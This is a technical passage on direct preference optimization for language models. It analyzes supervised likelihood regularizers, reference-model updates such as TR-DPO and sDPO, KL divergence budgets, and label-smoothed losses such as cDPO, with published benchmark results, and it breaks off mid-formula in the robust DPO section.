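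The table shows the NLL term's weight on the chosen response as a multiple of DPO's weight at the start of training, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$.

| Length of chosen response | Summed NLL | Averaged NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 20 times | 0.4 times |
| 300 tokens | 20 times | 0.07 times |
| 1,000 tokens | 20 times | 0.02 times |

*Rethinking DPO* warns that with these common settings the NLL term outweighs DPO on the chosen response by a factor of at least ten, but this is correct only when the NLL is summed over tokens. When it is averaged, the NLL weight on a 300-token response does not exceed DPO's until the margin reaches about 34 nats. Copying a published $\lambda$ into code that uses the other form changes the NLL term's strength by a factor equal to the response length.

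### The effect on divergence

If the chosen responses come from a distribution $\mu$, the average of the summed NLL term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right]=H(\mu)+\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(\mu)$ does not depend on the policy, so minimizing the NLL term is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from $\mu$, the distribution of chosen responses, to the policy.

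When the distribution of chosen responses, $\mu$, is close to the reference policy, the likelihood term penalizes KL(reference || policy). This is roughly the case when the reference generated both responses and a judge picked the better one. With such pairs, a response can be at most twice as common among the chosen responses as among the reference's samples, so a policy that matched $\mu$ exactly would have a KL(policy || reference) of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

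A finite dataset weakens this protection because the policy can memorize particular responses instead of learning their distribution. If a policy always gives the chosen response from the example above, which has a reference log-probability of −40, its divergence on that prompt is 40 nats. Training for many epochs with a large $\lambda$ makes such memorization more likely.

When a person or a different model wrote the chosen responses, the supervised likelihood term pulls the policy towards that writer. Suppose the reference has an average negative log-likelihood of 1.4 nats per token on these responses, while the writer's own entropy is 0.8 nats per token. The writer's divergence from the reference is then 0.6 nats per token, or 180 nats over 300 tokens, and a policy that learned to imitate the writer would diverge by the same amount. The pull is weaker if the developer fine-tuned the reference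 on the chosen responses, since the reference then already imitates the writer.

Even if $\mu$ matches the reference exactly, the likelihood term does not limit KL on the policy's own samples. In the measurement section's example, half the policy's probability moves to a response that the reference almost never produces. The KL is then 9.7 nats, but the summed NLL rises by only 0.69. If the NLL is averaged over 300 tokens and $\lambda$ is 1, this rise adds 0.0023 to the loss.

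The term can still remove some of the drift that DPO allows. In the first section's three-response example, with contradictory labels on $y_1$ and $y_2$, DPO alone let nearly all the probability move to $y_3$. Each of $y_1$ and $y_2$ is the chosen response in one pair, so the NLL term makes (0.5, 0.5, 0) the only minimum. This rules out the worst drift but is still 0.41 nats from the uniform reference.

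### The supervised loss as an adversarial regularizer

The main theoretical argument for the term comes from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. They start from a cautious way to choose a policy when the preference data leave the reward uncertain. For each policy, an imaginary adversary picks the reward model that makes the policy look worst, but pays a price if that reward model fits the preference data badly. The best policy is the one that does best against this adversary:

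$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-r(x,y')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r)$$

Here $y$ comes from the policy and $y'$ from a fixed baseline policy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the reward model's loss on the preference pairs, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adversary. If a policy relies on responses unlike any in the data, the adversary can give those responses low rewards without increasing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$.

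Three steps turn this into DPO with a supervised term.

1. Swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. This is valid under conditions on the set of possible reward models, described below.
2. Solve the inner maximum, which is now the standard RLHF objective for a known reward. Its solution is the exponential formula from the first section, and its value is $\beta\log Z(x)$.
3. Substitute $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. The $Z$ terms cancel, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ becomes the DPO loss, and the remaining part that depends on the policy is $-\eta\beta\log\pi(y'|x)$.

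The last expression is the NLL term with $\lambda=\eta\beta$, evaluated on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses as the baseline and call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

The guarantee assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward $r^*$ lies between 0 and $R$ and belongs to the set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward models considered. This set must have limited complexity, and the swap in step 1 also requires it to be compact and the objective to behave like a convex function of the reward model. The guarantee applies to the exact solution of the problem, which gradient descent on a neural network may not find.

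**Coverage.** The theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy $\pi$ that the data cover well enough. For a reward model $r$, let $e_r(y,y')$ be its error in the difference between the rewards of two responses. The coverage coefficient is

$$C(\pi)=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[e_r(y,y')\right]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[e_r(y_1,y_2)^2\right]}}\right\}$$

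The coefficient is small when any reward model that is accurate on the training pairs must also be accurate on the responses of $\pi$. It is infinite if a reward model can match the truth on every pair in the data distribution and still overrate the baseline relative to $\pi$. The data needs to cover only the comparison policy well, not every bad response that training might reach.

**Guarantee.** With $N$ preference pairs and suitable settings, the trained policy's expected true reward falls short of the comparison policy's by at most

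$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\left[\frac{\sqrt6}{4}\,(1+e^R)^2\,\bigl(C(\pi)^2+1\bigr)\,\iota+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

with high probability, where $\iota$ grows with the complexity of $\mathcal{R}$ and the required confidence. The KL in this bound belongs to the comparison policy, so the theorem limits the loss of quality but not the trained policy's own divergence.

The result is more useful for how the bound scales with the amount of data than for the bound's numerical value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $C$ is 1, $\iota$ is 10 and the comparison policy is 40 nats from the reference. With 60,000 pairs, the bound is about 0.85, nearly the whole range of the reward. The theorem's settings for $\eta$ and $\beta$ each shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so ten times as much data reduces the weight on the NLL term to about a tenth.

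### Results on reasoning tasks

Pang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the term can improve a model. Their method starts with Llama 2 70B Chat and a set of questions with known answers. In each round, the current model writes 20 or 30 solutions per question, and the researchers pair correct solutions with incorrect ones. They then train on these pairs with DPO and an averaged NLL term, and use the resulting model in the next round. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they use a beta of 0.1 and a $\lambda$ of 1.

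The table shows accuracy after the first round. ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Task | Before training | Supervised training on chosen solutions | DPO | DPO with NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 65.2% | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 79.8% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
| MATH | 12.5% | 16.8% | 12.4% | 17.7% |

The gains over DPO on GSM8K and MATH are far too large to be chance, but the 2-point gain on ARC-Challenge could be noise. On MATH, the preference pairs added little to the improvement from supervised training alone. On GSM8K, combining the two did much better than either alone. Pang and colleagues suggest that supervised training alone falls short because it also makes the incorrect solutions more likely.

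Supervised training before DPO did not replace the NLL term. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the chosen solutions, DPO reached only 60.3% on GSM8K, compared with 73.1% for DPO with the NLL term from the same starting point. Further rounds with the term raised the score to 81.6% by the fourth, although the last round added only half a point.

Falling probabilities do not fully explain these results. On GSM8K, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell under DPO and rose with the NLL term. But on MATH it rose slightly under DPO, and accuracy still did not improve. The researchers tracked only these log-probabilities, not KL. Each round also used the previous round's model as its reference, so the final model could have moved much further from the original than it did in any single round.

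Other reasoning results are smaller and less consistent. Liu and colleagues trained a Gemma 7B model with an averaged term and a $\lambda$ of 0.2. Its accuracy was 49.9% on GSM8K, compared with 45.3% for DPO, and 79.1% on ARC-Easy, compared with 75.7%. The two methods had nearly the same accuracy on ARC-Challenge and on a basic Python programming test.

*Rethinking DPO* reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on the public reasoning dataset UltraInteract, scored 27.5% on GSM8K with DPO and 26.9% with the NLL term added. With one run per method, that difference is well within the noise, but the result rules out a gain as large as the one on Llama 2 70B.

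The source of the solutions might explain part of the disagreement. Pang and colleagues trained mostly on the model's own solutions, and they caution that the term may be unnecessary when the responses come from other models. However, the Gemma model improved after training on a mixture of public datasets. The studies also differed in model size, label reliability and the strength of the DPO baseline.

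The term may also help preserve general knowledge. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO lowered the average score of Mistral-7B-Instruct on seven knowledge and common-sense tests by 2.8 points. DPO with a supervised term raised the average of one model in that study by 3.9 points over its score before any preference training, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the supervised term.

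### Results on open-ended chat

Chat prompts rarely have a single correct answer, so raising the probability of the chosen response improves output less directly. Liu and colleagues tested RPO by following the recipes for two Zephyr chat models. The beta series starts from Mistral 7B and uses UltraFeedback, and the Gemma series starts from Gemma 7B and uses a mixture of about 7,000 pairs. They kept the other settings the same for DPO and RPO.

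Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar loss in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with five values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.5, and 0.03 worked best. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates from both studies.

| Starting model | DPO, length-controlled | With NLL term, length-controlled | DPO, raw | With NLL term, raw |
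|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (Liu and colleagues) | 21.2% | 23.3% | 17.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 7B (Liu and colleagues) | 15.4% | 15.5% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3 8B (Yuan and colleagues) | 24.3% | 26.1% | 21.9% | 21.9% |

A score near 20% on this benchmark has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so only the change in Mistral's raw win rate is more than weak evidence of improvement. The Llama 3 result probably overstates the gain, because Yuan and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using scores on the same benchmark. They describe the improvement as marginal.

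Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare RPO with DPO on 150 held-out prompts per series. RPO won 56% of the comparisons in the beta series and 54% in the Gemma series. With a standard error of about 4 points, neither result is clearly different from 50%. MT-Bench scores rose by 0.10 for Mistral and 0.23 for Gemma.

On IFEval, which does not rely on a judge, *Rethinking DPO* found gains of less than 1 point over DPO for both Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. These chat studies all found gains, but much smaller ones than on GSM8K with Llama 2 70B.

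**The reported values of lambda are hard to reuse.** Yuan and colleagues write the NLL term as a sum over tokens, but they report that with $\lambda = 0.5$ the weighted term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the unweighted NLL must have been about 1.4 nats. That is plausible for an average token but not for a whole chat response, which suggests that their code averaged the NLL over tokens.

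Liu and colleagues give $\eta$ as 0.005 in the text, but their table of settings lists "eta" as 0.01 and 0.05. The table values are probably for $\beta$. If so, the formula $\lambda=\eta\beta$ gives the supervised term a weight of 0.00005 for the Mistral model, which is 1% of DPO's initial weight on the chosen response. If the code used $\eta$ directly as the supervised weight, it would equal DPO's initial weight.

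### DPO-Positive, a one-sided alternative

The NLL term keeps pushing the chosen response up even when it is already more likely than under the reference. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalizes only a fall below the reference's probability. As *Rethinking DPO* presents it, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\Delta-\lambda\max(0,-r_w)\bigr),\qquad r_w=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}$$

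If the chosen response is at least as likely under the policy as under the reference, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. Otherwise, the weight on the chosen response's gradient is $1+\lambda$ times the weight on the rejected one's.

In the earlier example, the policy at (−45, −60) has an $r_w$ of −0.5. With a $\lambda$ of 5, the penalty is 2.5 and the loss rises from 0.17 to 1.17, which is higher than before training. The policy at (−38, −53) incurs no penalty. This $\lambda$ multiplies an implicit reward inside the sigmoid, so its values are not comparable with those for the NLL term.

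DPO-Positive penalizes the policy only when its probability for a chosen response falls below the reference's, so the penalty does not push the policy to imitate another writer beyond that point. But a further fall in the rejected response's probability can outweigh the penalty, which also does not constrain responses outside the pair. In a toy experiment with four prompts and four responses each, *Rethinking DPO* found that DPO-Positive kept the probabilities of the chosen responses from falling but left substantial probability on some responses absent from the data, while DPO with the NLL term suppressed those responses.

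### Studies that measured KL

*Rethinking DPO* is the only one of these comparisons to report KL as well as chosen log-probabilities. The researchers trained a 0.5B Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback (about 600 pairs), with $\lambda = 1$ for the NLL term.

| Method | Chosen log-probability | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fell | Large |
| DPO with NLL term | Rose, with the chosen probability approaching 100% | Large |
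| DPO-Positive | Rose slightly | Small |

The NLL term stopped the probabilities from falling but did not keep the model near the reference. Memorizing the chosen responses would produce this result, and training for 100 epochs on so few pairs strongly encourages memorization. A normal one-epoch run with a small $\lambda$ might show less divergence than DPO alone, but this experiment does not test that.

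DPO-Positive kept divergence small but did not consistently improve quality. In separate full-scale runs, it scored 1.2 points above DPO on IFEval for the 0.5B model and 0.3 points below it for the 7B model. On GSM8K, it scored 1.6 points higher. The paper's own method, Bounded DPO, also stayed close to the reference and had the highest score in all three comparisons. It replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference's, which limits how much the loss can fall as that response becomes less likely.

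None of these studies compares output quality with and without the NLL term at the same KL. The reasoning gains could therefore come from better training at a given KL, a change in KL, or both. A developer can separate the two effects by adding $\lambda$ to the beta and learning-rate sweep described earlier, with values such as 0, 0.1 and 1 in the averaged form, and comparing win rate or accuracy among checkpoints with similar measured KL.

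## Updating the reference model during training

The controls described so far leave the reference policy fixed. Some developers instead replace it during training with a recent copy of the policy being trained. This can improve the output, but the policy can end up much further from the original model than you would expect from the loss.

### The two TR-DPO updates

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, call their method TR-DPO, after "trust region" methods, which restrict each optimization step to an area around the current point. It has two versions. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference's, they are

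$$\text{soft, every step:}\quad \theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}\qquad\qquad \text{hard, every }\tau\text{ steps:}\quad \theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\theta$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 gives standard DPO. A larger $\alpha$ or a smaller $\tau$ keeps the reference closer to the policy.

In the invented example from the first section, training produced a margin of 17 nats and a loss of 0.17. A hard update at that point would return the margin to 0 and the loss to 0.69, although the policy itself would not change. Training would then start widening the margin again.

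**The curvature argument.** The case for updating rests on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes as the policy moves. With respect to the margin, the curvature is

$$\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\Delta^2}=\beta^2\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

With a beta of 0.1, the curvature of the DPO loss is about 5,500 times smaller at a margin of 100 nats than at 0. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that once DPO starts to lower the probability of both responses in a pair, a flat loss makes the decline hard to reverse, so probability keeps moving to responses outside the data. Updating the reference shrinks the margins and restores the curvature.

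They tested the idea on the toy recurrent-network problem from the first section. Across 100 random seeds, DPO again moved probability onto paths outside the pair. Both versions of TR-DPO instead raised the probability of the chosen path and lowered that of the outside paths.

The DPO gradient suggests a simpler explanation for this result: standard DPO might have reached it too, with longer training or a higher learning rate. The reference affects a pair's gradient only through the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, so a new reference changes the gradient's size but not its direction. With a single pair and small SGD steps, DPO and TR-DPO follow the same path through parameter space, and TR-DPO gets further along it in the same number of steps.

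With many pairs, a hard update also changes their relative weights, because it resets every pair's weight to $\beta/2$, including pairs the policy has already separated. If the reference followed the policy exactly, the weights would stay at $\beta/2$, giving the same constant push as in Kruzhilov's less stable zero-beta runs. In the TR-DPO experiments, training became unstable with an $\alpha$ of 0.9 or a $\tau$ below 16.

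### How small moves add up

Suppose a developer trains in rounds, and each round reaches the RLHF optimum for the same reward $r$ and the same beta. The resulting policy becomes the reference for the next round. Each round multiplies the reference's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalizes, so after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original reference. This is the policy that a single round with a beta of $\beta/k$ would have produced.

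If the rewards of the original model's responses follow a normal distribution, the KL divergence from the original grows with the square of the number of rounds. The table shows this for rounds of 5 nats each with a beta of 0.1.

| Round | KL from that round's reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) | Beta that would give the same policy in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
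| 2 | 5 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 5 | 45 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 5 | 80 | 0.025 |

If every round pulls the model in the same direction, its total divergence from the original model grows with the square of the number of rounds. A developer with a 30-nat budget would then exceed it in the third round without measuring more than 5 nats from the reference in use. The total grows more slowly if the rounds pull in unrelated directions, with four rounds of 5 nats adding up to 20. Real rewards also have an upper limit, so the squared growth cannot continue indefinitely.

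### Better quality at a higher KL

At best, reference updates limit the model's distance from the current reference, although *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes them as a way to prevent excessive divergence. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that their better results came at higher KL from the original model, and in the comparison with ε-DPO described earlier, TR-DPO also moved further than standard DPO.

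The TR-DPO paper's main evidence comes from Pythia 2.8B models trained on Anthropic-HH with several betas. GPT-4 scored responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL, DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same. As KL increased, TR-DPO's scores peaked higher and began to fall later than DPO's.

TR-DPO with a beta of 0.03 moved about as far from the original model as DPO with a beta of 0.01. At this distance, TR-DPO scored clearly better than DPO and gave higher probabilities to both the chosen and rejected responses in the data. This suggests that less of its probability had moved to responses outside the data. Its responses were also generally shorter at a given KL, except in one low-beta run that repeated words.

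In this test, updating the reference model improved quality at a given divergence but increased divergence at a given beta. A developer who turns on updates without changing beta should therefore expect to use more of the budget. The test covers one model and one dataset, and the paper does not specify the direction of the measured KL. The researchers generated responses with top-k and top-p sampling, which would distort a KL estimate based on those responses.

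### Direct comparisons with DPO

The largest set of comparisons used Pythia models with 2.8B to 12B parameters and a beta of 0.05. GPT-4 compared TR-DPO with DPO on 500 test prompts from each dataset. The table leaves out ties.

| Model and update | Anthropic-HH, wins | Anthropic-HH, losses | TL;DR, wins | TL;DR, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B, soft ($\alpha$ = 0.6) | 42.4% | 32.4% | 46.4% | 41.8% |
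| 2.8B, hard ($\tau$ = 512) | 39.8% | 36.8% | 47.4% | 42.0% |
| 6.9B, soft | 35.0% | 40.6% | 40.0% | 47.8% |
| 6.9B, hard | 39.6% | 37.4% | 49.4% | 41.0% |
| 12B, soft | 40.0% | 36.0% | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| 12B, hard | 39.4% | 34.2% | 42.0% | 45.6% |

Each gap between wins and losses has a standard error of about 4 points, so only two of the eight gaps in TR-DPO's favour are clearly larger than chance would explain. The paper also reports the 2.8B hard-update result on Anthropic-HH a second time, with a gap of 7.6 points instead of 3.0.

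Gorbatovski and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\tau$ after trying several values on the 2.8B model, so the larger models are a fairer test. TR-DPO won four comparisons and lost four on the larger models. The soft update lost on both datasets at 6.9B, and both updates narrowly lost on TL;DR at 12B.

The results are much stronger for Llama 3 8B Base, which was fine-tuned on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, then trained on UltraFeedback with an $\alpha$ of 0.8 or a $\tau$ of 32.

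| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3% | 23.9% | 21.3% |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7% | 25.7% | 20.2% |

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores improved over DPO by only 3.2 points with soft updates and 2.5 with hard ones. The raw scores rose by about 9 points, so longer responses may account for much of that increase. On Arena-Hard, soft updates gained 2.1 points over DPO and hard updates lost 0.2.

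Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores in both Llama comparisons from the paper that introduced SimPO, another preference-training method, and replicated that paper's setup. These scores carry the same risk as the borrowed scores in the ε-DPO comparison. For example, Yuan and colleagues' DPO run on Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback scored 24.3% on the length-controlled measure, though their setup may have differed.

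The TR-DPO paper's sweep suggests that the borrowed score for the Base model is reasonable. The length-controlled score was 17.2% with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and 20.3% with a $\tau$ of 256, which allows only one update in the epoch. Both settings should be close to standard DPO. The gain from these scores to 27% is far larger than the noise, although choosing the best setting on the same benchmark inflates it slightly.

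Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude from the Pythia curves that lowering beta is not enough to match TR-DPO. They do not report KL for the Llama models, so it is unclear how much of the Llama gain a smaller beta could have produced.

On MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tasks, TR-DPO and DPO had almost the same average scores, but TR-DPO scored lower on MATH in all four Llama comparisons. Some of MixEval's tasks appear to contain very few questions, so the MATH results are only a reason to test mathematics separately.

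**Settings do not transfer well between datasets or models.** With a $\tau$ of 512, the reference updates twice in an epoch of Anthropic-HH and once in an epoch of TL;DR. It would never update in an epoch of UltraFeedback, which has only about 478 steps. The best frequency also differed between models. On Llama 3 Base, updating every 32 steps gave the highest score, while on Pythia 2.8B, updating every 64 steps lost to DPO by 51.0% to 29.6%.

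The soft-update setting is even harder to interpret. If the policy moves steadily, the reference trails it by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps, which is nine steps for an $\alpha$ of 0.1. A hard update every 16 steps leaves the reference about eight steps behind on average, so the two methods should behave similarly. But on Llama 3 Base, soft updates scored 17.2% and hard updates scored 26.4%. The gap may be because the soft updates ran less often than the paper describes, or because rounding in low-precision weights erased the smaller ones. A developer should check how quickly the reference actually moves before reusing a published $\alpha$.

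### Updates between rounds

A simpler approach is to update the reference only between training stages. *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) splits the preference data into chunks and runs DPO on each in turn. The model trained on each chunk becomes both the starting point and the reference for the next.

The reference arguably sets a lower bound, because DPO trains the policy to prefer the chosen response in each pair more strongly than the reference does. A reference that already prefers the chosen responses therefore sets a stricter target. In a preliminary test on two 7B models, replacing the usual reference with a model already trained with DPO raised the average score on four benchmarks by about 1.3 points.

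In the main experiment, they trained the 10.7B SOLAR model first on about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca and then on about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. They put OpenOrca first because the starting model already ranked more of its pairs correctly.

| Training | Average of four benchmarks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 69.51 | 58.80 |
| DPO on all the data at once | 72.67 | 67.90 |
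| sDPO, easier dataset first | 74.31 | 72.45 |
| sDPO, random split | 72.56 | 67.81 |

The run on randomly split data also updated the reference but did no better than ordinary DPO. The gain therefore seems to depend on the order of the data. A run with the easier dataset first and a fixed reference would show whether the update contributes anything, but the paper does not report one. About two-thirds of the gain in the average score came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions. Kim and colleagues also report a large gain on EQ-Bench, from 61.0 to 68.8, and a small one on MT-Bench.

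Their measurements give a real example of movement that is missed by comparing only with the current reference. On UltraFeedback, the average log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses was −38.6 nats for the original model, −25.1 after the first chunk and 84.4 after the second. The final margin was about 109 nats relative to the second stage's reference and about 123 relative to the original model.

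**Iterative DPO** usually updates the reference in the same way, but the policy also generates new responses for each round, and a judge or reward model labels them. This worked in Pang and colleagues' reasoning experiments, where responses could be checked against known correct answers, but repeated updates are riskier when the labels are noisier.

### How label errors pass into later references

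Suppose wrong labels in the first round leave a pair with a margin of −20 nats relative to the original reference. In the second round the labels are right, and 90% of judges prefer the better response. With a beta of 0.1, the best margin is $\log 9/0.1$, or about 22 nats, measured from whichever reference the loss uses. If the loss still uses the original reference, the target is +22. If it uses the first round's policy, the target is only +2 from the original, because the 22 nats are added to the erroneous −20. The initial corrective gradient on the margin is also weaker, at 0.05 instead of 0.088.

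Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, studied this problem by reversing some of the labels. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, with a 13B reward model labelling the new responses between rounds. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's response to the supervised model's. The last column shows the results for their method, which uses a merged reference.

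| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

Standard iterative DPO improved in every round when no labels were reversed, but peaked in the second round when 10% were reversed. The 1.8-point fall in the third round could be noise on 1,000 prompts, but the win rate on prompts from UltraFeedback fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, which is harder to attribute to noise.

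These results fit the idea that references inherit errors, but they do not isolate that effect. Each round started from the previous policy and added new reversed labels, so errors could have built up in the policy whichever reference the loss used. No run in the comparison kept the original reference throughout.

TPMM-DPO builds each new reference model by averaging the weights of the models from the rounds so far. It learns each model's share of the average by testing how well the merged model ranks the preference pairs, with an extra term that discourages relying on a single model. With 10% of labels reversed, the learned average reached 68.4% in the third round, compared with 63.7% for a simple average.

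Fu and Xue attribute the merged reference's improvement over iterative DPO to less accumulated noise. That can't be the whole explanation, because the improvement was 6.9 points with no reversed labels and 8.7 points with 10% reversed. Including older models may also keep the reference closer to the original, but they don't report KL divergence. The evidence comes from a single 3B model.

### Capping the reference's distance from the original

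In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained image generators and found that when they copied the policy into the reference every 32 steps, the model lost its ability to produce plausible images. They suggest that the reference had deteriorated and could no longer anchor the training.

The paper's solution is to monitor the reference's divergence from the initial model and freeze the reference once that divergence passes a threshold. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, capping updates this way alone raised the average win rate over the initial model from 69.4% to 76.8%, as judged by five automated scoring models. With the cap, the method beat the fixed-reference baseline at all three update frequencies tested. Resetting the reference to the initial model instead of freezing it gave almost no improvement.

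The cap applies only to the reference model, so the policy can keep changing. Kang and colleagues considered adding a KL penalty between the policy and the initial model, but rejected it because it could hinder exploration. A developer with a strict divergence budget may still want that penalty.

The cap also has to be well below the budget, because the two distances can combine. In the model used for the earlier table, the square roots of the divergences add when both moves go in the same direction. With a 30-nat budget and a reference frozen at 10 nats, the policy could then move only about 5 nats from the reference before reaching the limit. Kang and colleagues tested only image models and used images in the training data to estimate divergence, so their thresholds have no direct equivalent for text.

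### Keeping the original model as the measuring point

A developer can update the reference and still enforce a divergence budget by keeping a separate copy of the original model for measurement:

1. Save a frozen copy of the original reference before training and keep it through every round and restart. Some training code creates a reference from whichever checkpoint it loads, so resuming a run can update the reference by accident.
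2. Before each hard update, sample responses from the policy and measure its KL from the frozen copy. With soft updates, use the checkpoint schedule from the section on measurement.
3. Allow the update only if the upper end of the KL interval is below the cap. Once it is above, stop updating the reference.
4. Continue to measure the policy after the reference stops changing, and reject any checkpoint whose KL interval extends above the budget. Do not restart the budget at the beginning of a new round.
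5. Train standard DPO with a few smaller betas, and compare checkpoints that are equally far from the original model.

Updating the reference model adds little training time. In the UltraFeedback experiments, DPO training took about 4% longer with soft updates and 3% longer with hard ones. However, the developer must keep the current reference in memory, because they can no longer compute its log-probabilities once before training. The frozen original model can stay on disk between KL checks.

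## Label smoothing and losses with a target margin

In most preference datasets, each pair has a single label, so every pass through the data pushes the margin on that pair in the same direction. In DPO, the size of this push is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which shrinks as the margin $\Delta$ grows but never reaches zero. In the simple SGD model from the section on beta, a large margin grows with the logarithm of the amount of training. Training ten times as long adds $\log 10/\beta$ to the margin, or 23 nats at a beta of 0.1.

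Some alternative losses give the margin a finite target, while others correct for wrong labels. Developers can easily confuse the two, but one well-known correction for wrong labels pushes the margin up harder than DPO does.

### Conservative DPO

Label smoothing replaces a certain label with a slightly uncertain one. Mitchell applied it to DPO in 2023 and called the result conservative DPO (cDPO). The developer assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong (this $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the one in ε-DPO), and the loss on a pair becomes

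$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)+\varepsilon\beta\Delta$$

The second form follows from the identity $-\log\sigma(-z)=z-\log\sigma(z)$. It shows that cDPO is the DPO loss plus a charge proportional to the margin. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\bigl[\sigma(-\beta\Delta)-\varepsilon\bigr]$$

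which is zero when $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\varepsilon$. Solving for the margin gives

$$\Delta^*=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon$ and beta both at 0.1, the target margin is $(\log 9)/0.1$, or about 22 nats. Above that, the gradient reverses and pushes the margin back down.

| Assumed error rate | Target margin at beta 0.1 (nats) | Target margin at beta 0.01 (nats) |
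|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 460 |
| 0.05 | 29 | 294 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 220 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 139 |
| 0.3 | 8.5 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 4.1 | 41 |

The target margin matters only if training reaches it. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep, ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.01 reached a mean validation margin of 75 nats, whereas cDPO with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would stop at 220. Smoothing would still have weakened the first updates by 20%, because it reduces the initial size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin from $0.5\beta$ to $0.4\beta$. A smoothed run could therefore end closer to the reference model because it took smaller steps, even if no pair reached its target.

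cDPO's finite target margin comes from using an upper bound on the exact loss, not from the assumption that some labels are wrong. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that the cDPO loss is an upper bound on the exact negative log-likelihood of labels with random flips. On a pair with one consistent label, that exact loss keeps falling as the margin grows, as DPO's does.

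### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues propose a different correction, robust DPO (rDPO). They look for a loss whose average over random label flips equals the DPO loss on the correct label. If $\ell(\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, the solution is

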